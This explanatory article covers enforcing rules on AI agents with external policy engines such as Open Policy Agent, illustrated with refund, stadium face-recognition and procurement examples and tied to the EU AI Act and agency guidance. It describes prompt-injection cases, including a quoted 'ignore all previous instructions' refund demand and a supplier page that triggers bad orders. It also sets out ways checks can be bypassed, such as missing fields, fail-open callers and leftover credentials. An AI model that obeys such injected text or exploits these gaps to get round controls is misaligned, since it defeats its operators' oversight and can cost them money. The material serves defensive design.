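# Policy-as-code for AI systems: enforcing rules with policy engines outside the application

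## What a policy engine outside the application does

Policy-as-code means writing an organisation's rules in a machine-readable language, keeping them under version control, testing them like software, and having a program evaluate them. Cloud engineers have worked this way for years. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gives two typical rules: no storage bucket may be public, and every software image must carry a signature. Organisations now apply the same method to AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model proposes. The rules govern those actions, for example which refunds the agent may issue, whose records it may open, and where it may send email.

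A policy engine takes a proposed action, the rules and some facts, and returns a decision. It runs outside the application when it is separate from both the model and the program around the model. This separation is meant to keep the rules in force even when the model or that program goes wrong.

For example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and company rules require a manager's approval for any refund above 500 dollars. A customer complains about a damaged order, and the agent proposes a 900-dollar refund that no manager has approved.

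### The path of the request

The model cannot move money itself. It produces text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request to run a function. In this case the request is "issue refund", with an order number and the amount 900. The application code (the agent framework and whatever the retailer has built on it) parses the request and calls the function that pays. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by staff at Amazon's cloud division, argues for checking requests at this step. The model can affect the outside world only through the code that invokes tools, so a check there works the same way whatever led the model to make the request.

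With an external engine, the application sends the tool call to an enforcement point, which holds it and requests a decision from the policy engine. The engine needs the call, the requester's identity, and any facts the rule depends on, in this case whether an approval record exists for the refund. It finds no record and returns a denial. The enforcement point blocks the call from reaching the refund tool and sends a refusal to the application, which gives it to the model as the result of the call. The model can then tell the customer that a manager has to look at the case. For a refund of 200 dollars, the engine would have permitted the call and the tool would have issued the refund.

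A policy engine decides whether to allow a request, and a separate component enforces that decision. The standards call these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines the messages between them, so neither depends on how the other works internally. This separation allows one engine to serve many applications and lets auditors read the rules in one place. However, the engine can't block an action by itself. For example, a denial prevents a refund only if the enforcement point applies it and the refund tool accepts calls only from that point.

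*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the same arrangement for Google's own agents. Its example is a spending limit that blocks any purchase over 500 dollars and asks the user to confirm one between 100 and 500. Asking for confirmation in effect blocks the tool until the user approves, so it is not a separate outcome from allowing or blocking.

### Three places for the rule

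The easiest place to put the refund rule, "Never refund more than 500 dollars without a manager's approval," is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application puts in front of every conversation. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A customer's message, or a document the agent opens, can therefore carry text that the model follows as if the retailer had written it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent this attack, called prompt injection. Saboo and Dong (2026) work through an example in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. A customer with a damaged order worth 149 dollars tells a refund agent to ignore all previous instructions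 and asks for 10,000 dollars.

Rules in prompts also fail when nobody is attacking the system. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through simulated airline and retail customer service, with the full written policy in the prompt and an external monitor between the agents and their tools. Over four runs of each task, the monitor blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 pairings of a model with an airline task, and in 72 of 342 retail pairings. A block proves a breach only if the formal rules match the written ones, and the translation isn't guaranteed to be accurate. But on those same airline pairings, the agents' success rate was 31 percentage points higher with the monitor than without it, which suggests that many of the blocks caught real mistakes. Newer models may break the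 rules less often, but a prompt still can't block the violations that remain.

An if-statement in the application offers some protection. If the code refuses any amount above 500 unless a variable called "approved" is true, no wording of the customer's message changes the comparison. AWS accepts that such checks are more robust than prompts and objects mainly that they become hard to audit when scattered across many tools. A worse problem is that the if-statement protects only the code path it is on. Another developer may add a function for store credit, or a nightly job that retries failed refunds by calling the payment service directly, and neither passes through the check. The application may also set "approved" from the model's own summary of the conversation, which gives the customer control over the rule again. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report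 for the US Air Force, made the general point about operating systems that when developers add checks ad hoc, nobody can determine whether every part that needs a check has one.

An external engine puts the rule out of reach of both the conversation and the application's developers, but the rule can still be wrong. Saboo and Dong's demonstration gateway blocks any update to the orders table unless the text of the query contains "149.00", the order total in their example. A query that set the refund to 10000.00 and mentioned 149.00 in a trailing comment would pass. A production rule would compare numbers, but even a rule that does so correctly can have gaps. Two refunds of 450 dollars on the same order each stay below the retailer's limit, so the rule has to count what the company has already refunded on that order. Díaz and colleagues concede that comprehensive rules for a large range of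 actions are hard to write, and that a fixed rule may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in a situation its writers did not foresee.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a mechanism comes from the same 1972 report. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Earlier defences had kept outsiders out, but Anderson and his panel had to assume a malicious user with legitimate access. An agent that holds a refund tool and has just read a hostile message fits much the same description. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The report sets three requirements for it.

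- It must be tamper proof. In the refund case, neither the agent nor the application can edit the rule, replace the engine or switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named this property complete mediation. Every refund passes the check, including those from the nightly job.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that leave nothing out. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two properties hold.

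Anderson tests the Honeywell operating system GCOS III against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which was a kind of reference check. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the check suspended, so the system did not always invoke it. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the reference monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Attackers in several security exercises had already broken in.

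*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) says that any programs that run without the check are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. It applies this requirement even to the operating system. The components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold are now called the trusted computing base. By the same reasoning, an agent framework that can call the payment service without the check belongs to the trusted computing base of the refund rule, wherever an architecture diagram places it.

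According to Anderson, the concept assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that communications between users and the system are secure, and that the hardware works. Even a perfect monitor will release the 900 dollars if the login system wrongly identifies the customer as a manager.

### Combining rules, and missing answers

A real policy contains many rules, and they can conflict. Suppose the retailer permits refunds of up to 500 dollars, permits larger ones with a manager's approval, and forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. Two conventions settle most cases. Under default deny, the engine blocks an action unless some rule allows it. Under deny-overrides, a rule that forbids an action takes precedence over any rule that allows it, regardless of evaluation order.

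| Proposed refund | Rule that allows it | Rule that forbids it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars, order 10 days old | 500-dollar limit | none | allowed |
| 900 dollars, no approval, order 10 days old | none | none | blocked by default deny |
| 900 dollars, approved, order 120 days old | manager's approval | 90-day limit | blocked by deny-overrides |

The engine blocks the refund in the middle row because no rule allows it. A requirement for approval can therefore become a denial without anyone writing a prohibition. Default deny also covers actions that nobody thought about. If the agent gains a store-credit tool next month, it can't use the tool until someone writes a rule allowing it; under the opposite default, it could use the tool from the first day. In the design of Palumbo and colleagues, however, each deployment sets the default that applies when the rules yield neither a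 permission nor a denial.

Sometimes the engine cannot reach a decision, for example because the database with the approval records is down or the engine has crashed. OASIS's *XACML v4.0*, a draft of a long-standing access-control standard, defines four possible results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when the evaluation fails. A crashed engine returns none of these. The enforcement point then either fails closed and blocks the action, or fails open and lets it through.

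Even if the rules deny by default, an error handler in the enforcement point can treat a timeout as permission, so the system's behavior during an engine outage has to be chosen separately. If the system fails closed, an outage stops every refund, including legitimate ones. If it fails open, the business keeps running, but an attacker has a reason to overload the engine before requesting a refund. A retailer might reasonably fail open for delivery date lookups and closed for payments.

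### What it means not to trust the application

If a policy engine "does not trust application code," no bug in the application or manipulation of it can produce a forbidden effect. This claim holds only if the 900-dollar refund still fails when an attacker can make the application run any code.

To stop a compromised application from making payments, an external engine needs the application to hold no credentials for the payment service and have no other route to it. If the application keeps a payment key in its configuration, an attacker can use the key and bypass the enforcement point. This kind of access is common. Saboo and Dong note that in most systems with several agents, every process reaches the database through the same shared pool of connections. One remedy is to keep the credential outside the application. The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built can add a credential to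 a web request on the server side after allowing the request, so the agent never needs to hold it. The payment service must also refuse callers that do not come through the enforcement point. Without these arrangements, the engine protects against a confused model but not against a compromised application.

According to David C, the potential damage of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A sound enforcement point limits this, but the attacker can still do whatever the rules allow. For this retailer, the worst case might be a 500-dollar refund on every recent order.

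### Four questions for any such system

How much protection an external engine gives depends on the answers to four questions.

- What must the organisation still trust? The list always includes the engine, the enforcement point and whoever can change the rules. It often includes more, such as an interception layer that runs inside the agent's own process.
- Who supplies the facts? AWS distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a signed login token beyond the model's influence, from tool inputs, which the model writes. The refund amount can safely come from the model, because the tool will pay exactly the amount that the engine checked. An order date cannot. Yet a 90-day refund rule in the same post takes the order date from the tool inputs, so a manipulated model could get past it by stating a later date, unless the tool checks the date itself.
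- What escapes the check? Direct network connections are the obvious case, and ordinary text is an easy one to miss. In one of the prompt-injection tests by Palumbo and colleagues, the attacks that still succeeded worked through the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not cover. A refund agent with no way to pay 900 dollars can still promise it in writing.
- What happens when the check fails? Documentation may not settle this. An operator can find out by stopping the engine on a test system and sending the refund again.

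## From laws and company rules to machine-checked conditions

The retailer's refund rule suits a policy engine because it contains a number and a role. The engine compares the 900-dollar refund with the 500-dollar limit and looks for a manager's approval. Many rules start out vaguer. A company can rewrite its own rules until software can test them, for example by changing "take care with large refunds" to "a manager approves anything above 500 dollars". Because it can't rewrite a law, it has to choose testable conditions to represent the legal duty, and then work out how much of the duty those conditions cover.

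Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers records, and Article 14 covers human oversight. Both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are mainly the uses listed in Annex III, such as identifying people from a distance by their faces, and AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The refund agent probably falls outside both annexes. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

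### What Articles 12 and 14 require

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The log must be able to capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

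An engine can enforce a stricter rule than Article 12 requires. The enforcement point can hold each tool call until the log has stored an entry for it, so that no action runs unrecorded. The drawback is that a log outage then stops all work that depends on those calls.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is harder to turn into conditions. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must deliver the system so that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table lists these five alongside the two logging duties that software can test most easily.

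| Duty | What software can test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically | The log holds an entry for each tool call | Whether the entries would reveal a risk |
| Record who verified a biometric match | The entry names people in the staff directory | Whether those people did the checking |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The overseer passed a course this year | Whether the overseer understood the system |
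| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The overseer caught errors that the deployer planted | Whether the overseer is alert today |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen displayed the supporting evidence | Whether the overseer read it correctly |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The override function works for the overseer's account | Whether the overseer would dare to use it |
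| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | No tool call goes through after the stop command | Whether the resulting state is safe |

An operator can test the stop function by pressing stop on a test system and confirming that the enforcement point releases nothing afterwards. This test doesn't show whether the agent stopped at a safe point. If the refund agent halts after the payment service has paid a customer but before the order database has recorded the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Engineers have to decide which halting points are safe before a rule can refer to them.

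Understanding and attention can't be checked directly, so any rule about them has to use a substitute. Whether an overseer catches deliberately planted errors is better evidence than a course certificate, because it measures what the overseer does. A rule might also reject any approval that arrives within five seconds of the request, but an overseer in a hurry can get around it by leaving the window open for six seconds.

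The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" sets no threshold, so somebody in the organisation must decide what is proportionate for a particular system, and the engine then enforces that person's reading of the law. If a regulator reads the article differently, the engine will have enforced the wrong rule even though it ran correctly.

The five abilities also do not require anyone to approve an action before it runs, although an overseer must be able to override or stop the system. A company that requires a manager's signature for each large action has chosen one way of providing oversight, and a stricter one than the text requires.

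### One duty translated into a rule

Article 14 does contain one duty structured like an access rule. In remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium operator uses face recognition at its gates to find fans it has banned, in a country whose law permits this. When the cameras report a match, an agent can cancel that person's ticket. The translation begins with the list of actions that count. Cancelling a ticket is a tool call, so an enforcement point can hold it. The operator then writes the condition:

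```
permit cancel_ticket for match M
if there are two reviews, A and B, such that
    A and B both concern match M
    A and B both have the result "confirmed"
    A and B come from different people
    both people are on today's list of qualified reviewers
    neither person could see the other's result before answering
```

The next step is to choose a source for each fact. The match number should come from the face recognition system, the reviews from the tool in which staff compare the photographs, and the list of reviewers from the personnel department. None of them should come from the agent, because a manipulated model could invent two reviews. At run time, the engine must also check that the reviews are genuine and belong to this cancellation, as it must for any rule that requires approval.

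With default deny, the decisions follow from what the engine finds.

| What the engine finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two confirmations from different qualified people | allowed |
| One confirmation | blocked |
| Two confirmations from the same person | blocked |
| One confirmation and one rejection | blocked |
| Two confirmations, but one reviewer is not on today's list | blocked |
| No answer from the review database | blocked, if the system fails closed |

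Default deny fits the word "unless" in the law well, but only while no other rule permits the same action. If the box office has a general permission to cancel tickets for customers who want refunds, the agent could use it to cancel the banned fan's ticket without any review. The operator therefore also needs a rule that forbids any cancellation based on a match unless both reviews exist. Under deny-overrides, this prohibition takes precedence over the general permission.

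Missing facts are more dangerous in a prohibition than in a permission. If the review database returns no result, the engine can't evaluate the prohibition. An engine that skips rules it can't evaluate would then apply the box office's permission and release the cancellation. The operator has to make sure the engine treats a missing result as zero reviews.

The words "based on a match" are also hard to enforce, because an agent that has received the match might file the cancellation as an ordinary customer refund. A cautious operator would block every cancellation for a ticket with an open match, whatever reason the agent gives. This stops mislabeled cancellations, but it also delays a wrongly matched fan who really does want a refund.

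### What the translation loses

The finished rule checks less than the law requires. It counts two button presses as "verified", but two tired reviewers can confirm a blurred photograph. It counts the reviews as done "separately" if the screen hides the other reviewer's result, but the reviewers may sit at the same desk and talk. It counts two staff accounts as "natural persons", but a reviewer could let a script log in and answer. A language model could grade the reviewers' written reasons, but the rule would then depend on a model's judgement again.

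The rule is also stricter than the law in places. If a clerk forgets to renew a competent reviewer's entry on the list, the engine rejects that reviewer's confirmation.

The largest gap between the law and the machine-checked condition is in which actions they cover. The legal duty covers any action or decision by the deployer, but the policy engine checks only tool calls. A guard who sees the match on a screen and leads the fan away has acted on the identification without a tool call. The operator can reduce this risk by showing guards only matches that two people have confirmed. Otherwise, compliance depends on training and discipline.

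The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A policy engine can't determine whether this exception applies in a given country, so a lawyer has to decide, and the decision enters the rule as a fixed setting. Anyone who can change that setting can switch off the requirement, so the setting needs the same protection as the rule.

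### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include the stadium's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I.

Older articles give an earlier date. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2*, by a developer who posts as t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, dates the full obligations from 2 August 2026, which was the date before the amendment. The confusion may arise partly because other parts of the Act did start to apply that day. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the transparency rules and the start of enforcement for the prohibitions and for general-purpose models under that date.

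The same developer complains that the Act sets no technical standard for "automatic recording". The European Union says compliance became a heavier burden than expected partly because standards were prepared late. The postponement has not changed the logging duty. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12* has the same wording under the new dates. A company that writes its logging rules now should therefore expect to revise them when the standards arrive, which is easier if it keeps the rules separate from the application.

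The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that define which kinds of system an assessment body may examine, but this code creates no duty for the companies that run agents.

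### Two non-binding texts on agents

The AI Act's oversight duties cover all high-risk AI and include nothing specific to tool calls. Two other publications deal with agents directly. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the responsible ministry, MDDI, presents as guidance in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint work of six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

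Both texts recommend giving an agent only the tools and data that its task needs. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that is easy to write as code, which is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a junior clerk may refund at most 100 dollars, an agent working for that clerk has the same limit, even if it can refund 500 for somebody else. The engine therefore needs a record of whom the agent is acting for, which IMDA recommends keeping. IMDA also acknowledges that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual and so work poorly for agents that serve several users or start other agents. Authorisation systems, it says, usually fix permissions in advance, while an agent's permissions may need to change with the task and the risk.

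The six agencies pay more attention to when the check takes place. In one of their scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets, and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Making a fresh decision for each request could stop this, but only if the facts behind the decision have changed by then. If the engine still holds the compromised component's old permissions, it will allow the request again.

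The agencies also advise preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Their most cautious recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for many of the payments and deletions that companies write approval rules for.

On approval, IMDA proposes checkpoints for four sorts of action.

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data. An engine can apply this rule once someone has marked the data as sensitive.
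- Irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. A list of tools covers most of them.
- Unusual behaviour. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median distance, which an engine can test if a trusted system supplies the median.
- Actions above a limit that the user has set, for example purchases over a certain amount.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are firmer, saying that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. System designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, never the agent. To follow this, a company would write "ask a manager if the refund is above 500 dollars" rather than "ask a manager if the refund seems risky," which leaves the decision to the model. The agencies suggest checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion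 of critical records, and want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In uncertain situations the agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer, which amounts to failing closed.

IMDA expects approvers to grow tired of alerts and to trust a system that has worked well so far, the same over-reliance that Article 14 addresses. To improve the quality of approvals, IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, training in common failures, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. A policy engine can refuse approvals from a department whose last audit is more than six months old, but people still have to do the audit by reviewing a sample of past approvals and judging whether the approver should have given them.

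### Outcomes, and where the check runs

None of these texts requires a company to enforce its rules outside the application. The AI Act's two-person rule comes closest to requiring a strict outcome, since oversight measures must "ensure" that no action precedes the verification. But Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. The stadium operator could try to comply by instructing staff, adding an if-statement to the ticketing application, or using an external engine.

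The external engine's advantage is that it makes it easier for the operator to prove the rule was followed. With checks inside the application, an inspector would have to examine every piece of code that can cancel a ticket. If only the enforcement point holds the credential for the ticketing system, the inspector can concentrate on that component, its rules and its records of past decisions. Together, these provide good evidence that no cancellation went through without two confirmations on file. The inspector has to find out by other means whether the two reviewers were competent and what the guards did.

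IMDA's advice on permissions and approval likewise describes results and leaves the architecture to the organisation. The six agencies go further, recommending guardrails that agents cannot override and a "centralised policy decision point for each request". A central decision point sits outside any single application, but a company could follow the recommendation with an application that queries the central engine and then enforces the decision in its own code. The company would still have to trust the application to enforce the decision. The agencies offer their recommendations as best practice and state that they should not be treated as legal advice.

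## Open Policy Agent: decisions returned to a program that must obey them

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that belongs to the CNCF. It returns decisions but does not enforce them, so applications commonly query a central OPA engine and enforce the answer in their own code. Engineers already use OPA to control cloud servers, software releases and web interfaces, so a company may well have it running before it deploys an agent.

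### From a query to a decision

OPA evaluates an input, which describes the request, against rules and reference data that it has loaded in advance. The input arrives as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The rules are in Rego, a language designed for this purpose. A simple version of the retailer's refund rule might look like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if input.amount <= data.refund_limit

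allow if input.approval.approver in data.managers
```

The amount and the approval come from the input, while the limit and the list of managers come from the reference data. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so a refund passes if it is within the limit or a manager approved it. A real rule would also need to check that the approval is genuine and belongs to this refund.

For the 900-dollar refund with no approval, the comparison with the limit fails. The approval rule refers to an approver field that the input lacks, so the expression is "undefined" in Rego, which means it has no value and is different from false. Since neither rule succeeds, the default line sets the answer to false.

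If the author had left out the default line, the decision would be undefined. According to Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA*, the reply would then have the HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success, but would lack the "result" field that holds the decision. What happens next depends on how the developer wrote the calling program.

| Situation | OPA's reply | Caller that blocks only on "false" | Caller that releases only on "true" |
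|---|---|---|---|
| A rule allows the refund | 200, result true | released | released |
| No rule allows it, and the default applies | 200, result false | blocked | blocked |
| No rule allows it, and there is no default | 200, no result | released | blocked |
| OPA has not loaded the rules yet | 200, no result | released | blocked |
| The input is malformed | 400, an error | depends on its error handling | blocked |

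A caller should therefore let an action proceed only if OPA explicitly permits it. The default line can't replace this precaution because it is part of the rule file, which a newly started OPA may not have downloaded yet.

In 2025 a developer posting as Robinyo reported that APISIX, a gateway for web services, had logged an OPA reply as an invalid decision because the "result" field was missing. When a decision is undefined, OPA's separate address for webhooks returns a 404 error instead of a reply without a result, according to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*.

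### Where OPA runs, and who can change its rules

OPA usually runs as a sidecar, a separate process next to the application that answers queries over HTTP. Go programs can instead include OPA as a library, and other programs can run rules compiled to WebAssembly, a portable binary format. Open Policy Agent rates WebAssembly as the fastest option and HTTP as the slowest. Unlike the sidecar, the two faster options put the engine inside the application's process, where an attacker who controls the application can alter the engine too.

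Even a separate process needs protection, because its interface accepts new rules as well as queries. By default, OPA listens on a port of the machine it runs on, so an agent that can run shell commands there might replace the refund rule with one that allows everything. OPA refuses such changes to rules it loaded from a bundle, but Open Policy Agent still tells operators to secure the interface.

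A bundle is a compressed archive of rules and data that OPA downloads from a server. The example configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* has OPA check for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. If the retailer lowers its refund limit from 500 to 300 dollars, some copies of OPA may briefly still allow a 400-dollar refund while others already block it. Reference data arrives with the same delay, which is acceptable for a list of managers, but approvals that managers give from minute to minute fit better in the input.

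Operators can sign their bundles. OPA then activates a new bundle only if its signature is valid, and otherwise keeps the old one and reports the failure. If the operator has not set up signatures, OPA activates unsigned bundles, so whoever controls the bundle server controls the rules.

### Decision logs

According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, OPA can log each decision with the input, the result, the time and the revision of the bundle. The revision lets an auditor recover the exact rules that applied to a refund. Each decision also has an identifier, which the caller can store with the payment.

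The auditor needs that link because the log records what OPA returned, which may differ from what the application did. If the application ignores a denial and pays 900 dollars, the log contains an ordinary denial. An auditor can detect the breach only by comparing the log with the payment service's records.

The log can also have gaps. Operators can write rules that remove passwords from entries or leave out whole decisions. OPA uploads entries in batches and retries failed uploads, but it drops entries that exceed the maximum rate if the operator has set one. A company that wants every action recorded therefore can't rely on this log alone.

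### A Rego policy for agent actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book published as a preprint in October, includes an OPA policy for agents. In its example, a procurement agent compares suppliers' quotes and can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. The agent places forty bad orders because it follows an instruction on a supplier's catalogue page. Conventional access control would not stop it, since the agent has a valid identity and permission to use the ordering system. The policy (Code 5.1 in the book) therefore also checks the action and where the instruction came from.

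Code 5.1 starts from "deny". It returns "allow" only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent has an identity, and its credential lasts at most 900 seconds, which limits how long a thief could use it.
- The agent has an unexpired delegation for the current task. A delegation records what a person, the principal, has authorised the agent to do.
- The delegation covers both the tool and the class of action, and it grants no tool that the delegator lacked.
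- Any data that leaves the company goes to a destination on the delegation's list.
- The task is within its limits on steps and spending.
- The instruction came from the principal or the system prompt.
- The action is reversible, and its value does not exceed the threshold for its class.

The policy can also return "review", which sends the action to a person. The calling program, not OPA, has to hold the action, find a reviewer and record the answer. The book's code excerpt omits the review rule, so the reader has to rely on the book's description of the results to tell which actions are sent for review and which are denied.

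Darapaneni and colleagues evaluated the policy for seven classes of action: read, draft, notify, update, order, pay and delete. They tested each class at six values between 0 and 100,000 rupees, once with an instruction from the principal and once with an instruction from retrieved content, such as a web page the agent had opened. All other conditions held. They report that, on the principal's instructions, the agent may read and draft at any value and make updates below a threshold, while every order, payment and deletion goes to review because it is irreversible. On instructions from retrieved content, the policy permits nothing irreversible, and even a read needs review.

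Their totals for the 84 combinations are 7 allowed, 42 for review and 35 denied. But in the description, reading and drafting are allowed at all six values, which already makes 12 allowed combinations, so either the totals or the description must be wrong.

The policy cannot reliably detect a planted instruction from its wording, so it relies on the instruction's origin and is stricter with retrieved content. A supplier has no authority to spend the buyer's money, however reasonable the text on its page looks. Reads can also do harm. For example, a planted instruction could make the agent open confidential contracts as a first step towards leaking them.

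However, an action can depend on more than the instruction behind it. If the buyer asks for the cheapest bearings and a catalogue page lists a false price, that price determines which bearings are ordered, even though the instruction came from the buyer. Under Code 5.1, a person would review the order but might see the same false price.

The main drawback is that every order from the procurement agent would have to wait for a person to review it, even a 500-rupee order that the buyer had requested. Raising the value threshold wouldn't help, because irreversible orders go to a person whatever their value. The company would have to treat orders that it can cancel as reversible, or accept that the agent only prepares orders.

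### What the twelve tests cover

The book supplies twelve test cases. A Python program that reproduces the policy's logic passes all of them, and on a machine with OPA installed, the test suite also runs the inputs through OPA and compares the answers. The tests involve no working agent, attacker or reviewer, so they don't show how many bad orders the policy would stop in a company or how many good ones it would delay.

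The printed code also has a gap when fields are missing. It classes an action as irreversible if the "reversible" field is false, and it requires that the action is not irreversible. If the caller omits the field, the comparison is undefined, so Rego treats "not irreversible" as true and the action meets the requirement.

If the principal asks the agent to delete a record, the deletion has a value of 0 and exceeds no threshold. The request goes to a person if the "reversible" field is present, but the agent can delete the record on its own if the field is missing. A missing destination field also counts as no outside destination, and a class of action with no entry in the threshold table has no value limit apart from the task's budget. A rule that required "reversible" to equal true would block the deletion when the field was missing.

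A calling program that expects true or false could also release an action that OPA denied. OPA returns "allow", "review" or "deny" as text, and Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty text as true.

### Who writes the input

OPA can't verify that an input is true. Code 5.1 accepts any non-empty agent identity and compares the delegation's expiry with a time supplied in the same input, so its protection depends on who fills in those fields.

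Darapaneni and colleagues place a proxy between the agent and every tool to enforce OPA's decisions. The proxy builds OPA's input itself and can take most of the facts in it from sources the agent doesn't control.

| Fact | Where the proxy can get it | Risk if the agent supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and credential lifetime | The credential, after verification | Another agent's name passes |
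| Delegation | A signed token, after verification | The agent grants itself every tool |
| Tool | The call that the proxy will forward | None, if the proxy forwards the same call |
| Value of an order | The supplier's price and the quantity | A low figure stays under the threshold |
| Class and reversibility | A fixed table of tools | A deletion passes as a reversible update |
| Steps taken and money spent | The proxy's own counter | The total stays at zero |
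| Source of the instruction | The agent's runtime, the program that runs the model | A supplier's instruction passes as the buyer's |

The source of the instruction is the hardest fact to secure. The proxy receives the call but not the text that led to it, so the agent's runtime has to label the origin. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised runtime could apply the wrong label. They propose using two models, so that the model reading untrusted content has no access to tools. Without this separation, the agent's runtime remains part of the trusted computing base for the rule meant to stop the forty orders. The identity, delegation and budget checks can still hold if the runtime fails, provided the proxy verifies those facts itself.

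The proxy also closes the gap between a decision and its enforcement, provided that it alone holds the credentials for the ordering system.

### Arcjet: the application acts on the answer

In September 2026, the security company Arcjet launched a product for agents that uses OPA and Rego but leaves enforcement to the application. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* reports that security teams can write and change policies without redeploying the application. A policy might restrict who an email tool can send to or the size of a refund. Arcjet returns a decision before the action runs, and the application can then stop the action, ask a person to approve it or give the agent an explanation.

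In the retailer's case, a developer would add a call to Arcjet's guard function just before the code that pays the refund. According to Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, the call contains a label that selects the policy, named inputs that carry facts such as the amount, and an optional "actor" field that identifies the user. Arcjet relies on the application to supply all of these correctly. If the application sends an amount from the model's summary of the conversation but the refund tool pays the amount in the tool call, Arcjet checks the wrong number. If the label has a typo, no remote policy matches, and Arcjet reports the status "NOT_CONFIGURED". If the developer forgets to guard the nightly job that retries failed refunds, Arcjet never receives a query about those refunds.

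This arrangement lets the application use information that a proxy may not have, such as which customer has logged in, and guard a function that runs entirely inside the program. Arcjet also offers wrappers that combine the check and the tool for common agent frameworks, so a developer can't easily call one without the other.

Having the application enforce OPA's decisions can work as well as a proxy against a manipulated model, provided the developer has guarded every route and supplies the right facts. It offers no protection if the application itself is compromised, because the attacker can skip the check or ignore the decision. Arcjet advises developers to test the decision and also confirm that the tool did not run after a denial. This would catch a caller that mishandles the decision, but not a payment route that nobody thought to test.

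Using Rego doesn't determine where enforcement happens. Microsoft also uses Rego in its Agent Governance Toolkit. Cisco's *Policies* describes DefenseClaw, a gateway that chooses "allow", "ask" or "deny" for each event and can use Rego for the operator's own rules.

### When no decision arrives

The calling program determines what happens when OPA is unavailable. If OPA stops, a proxy that fails closed blocks every tool call routed through it, including harmless reads. OPA's documentation recommends running it on the same machine as the application, partly so that decisions remain available when the network is down.

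Losing the bundle server is harder to notice. OPA keeps answering queries with the last rules and data it loaded, so it may still allow refunds approved by a manager who lost that authority this morning. If OPA restarts during the outage, it can use a copy saved on disk only if the operator has turned on that option. Otherwise it starts without rules and returns replies with no result. OPA's health check can include the state of the bundles, and a proxy could use it to hold all calls until the rules have arrived.

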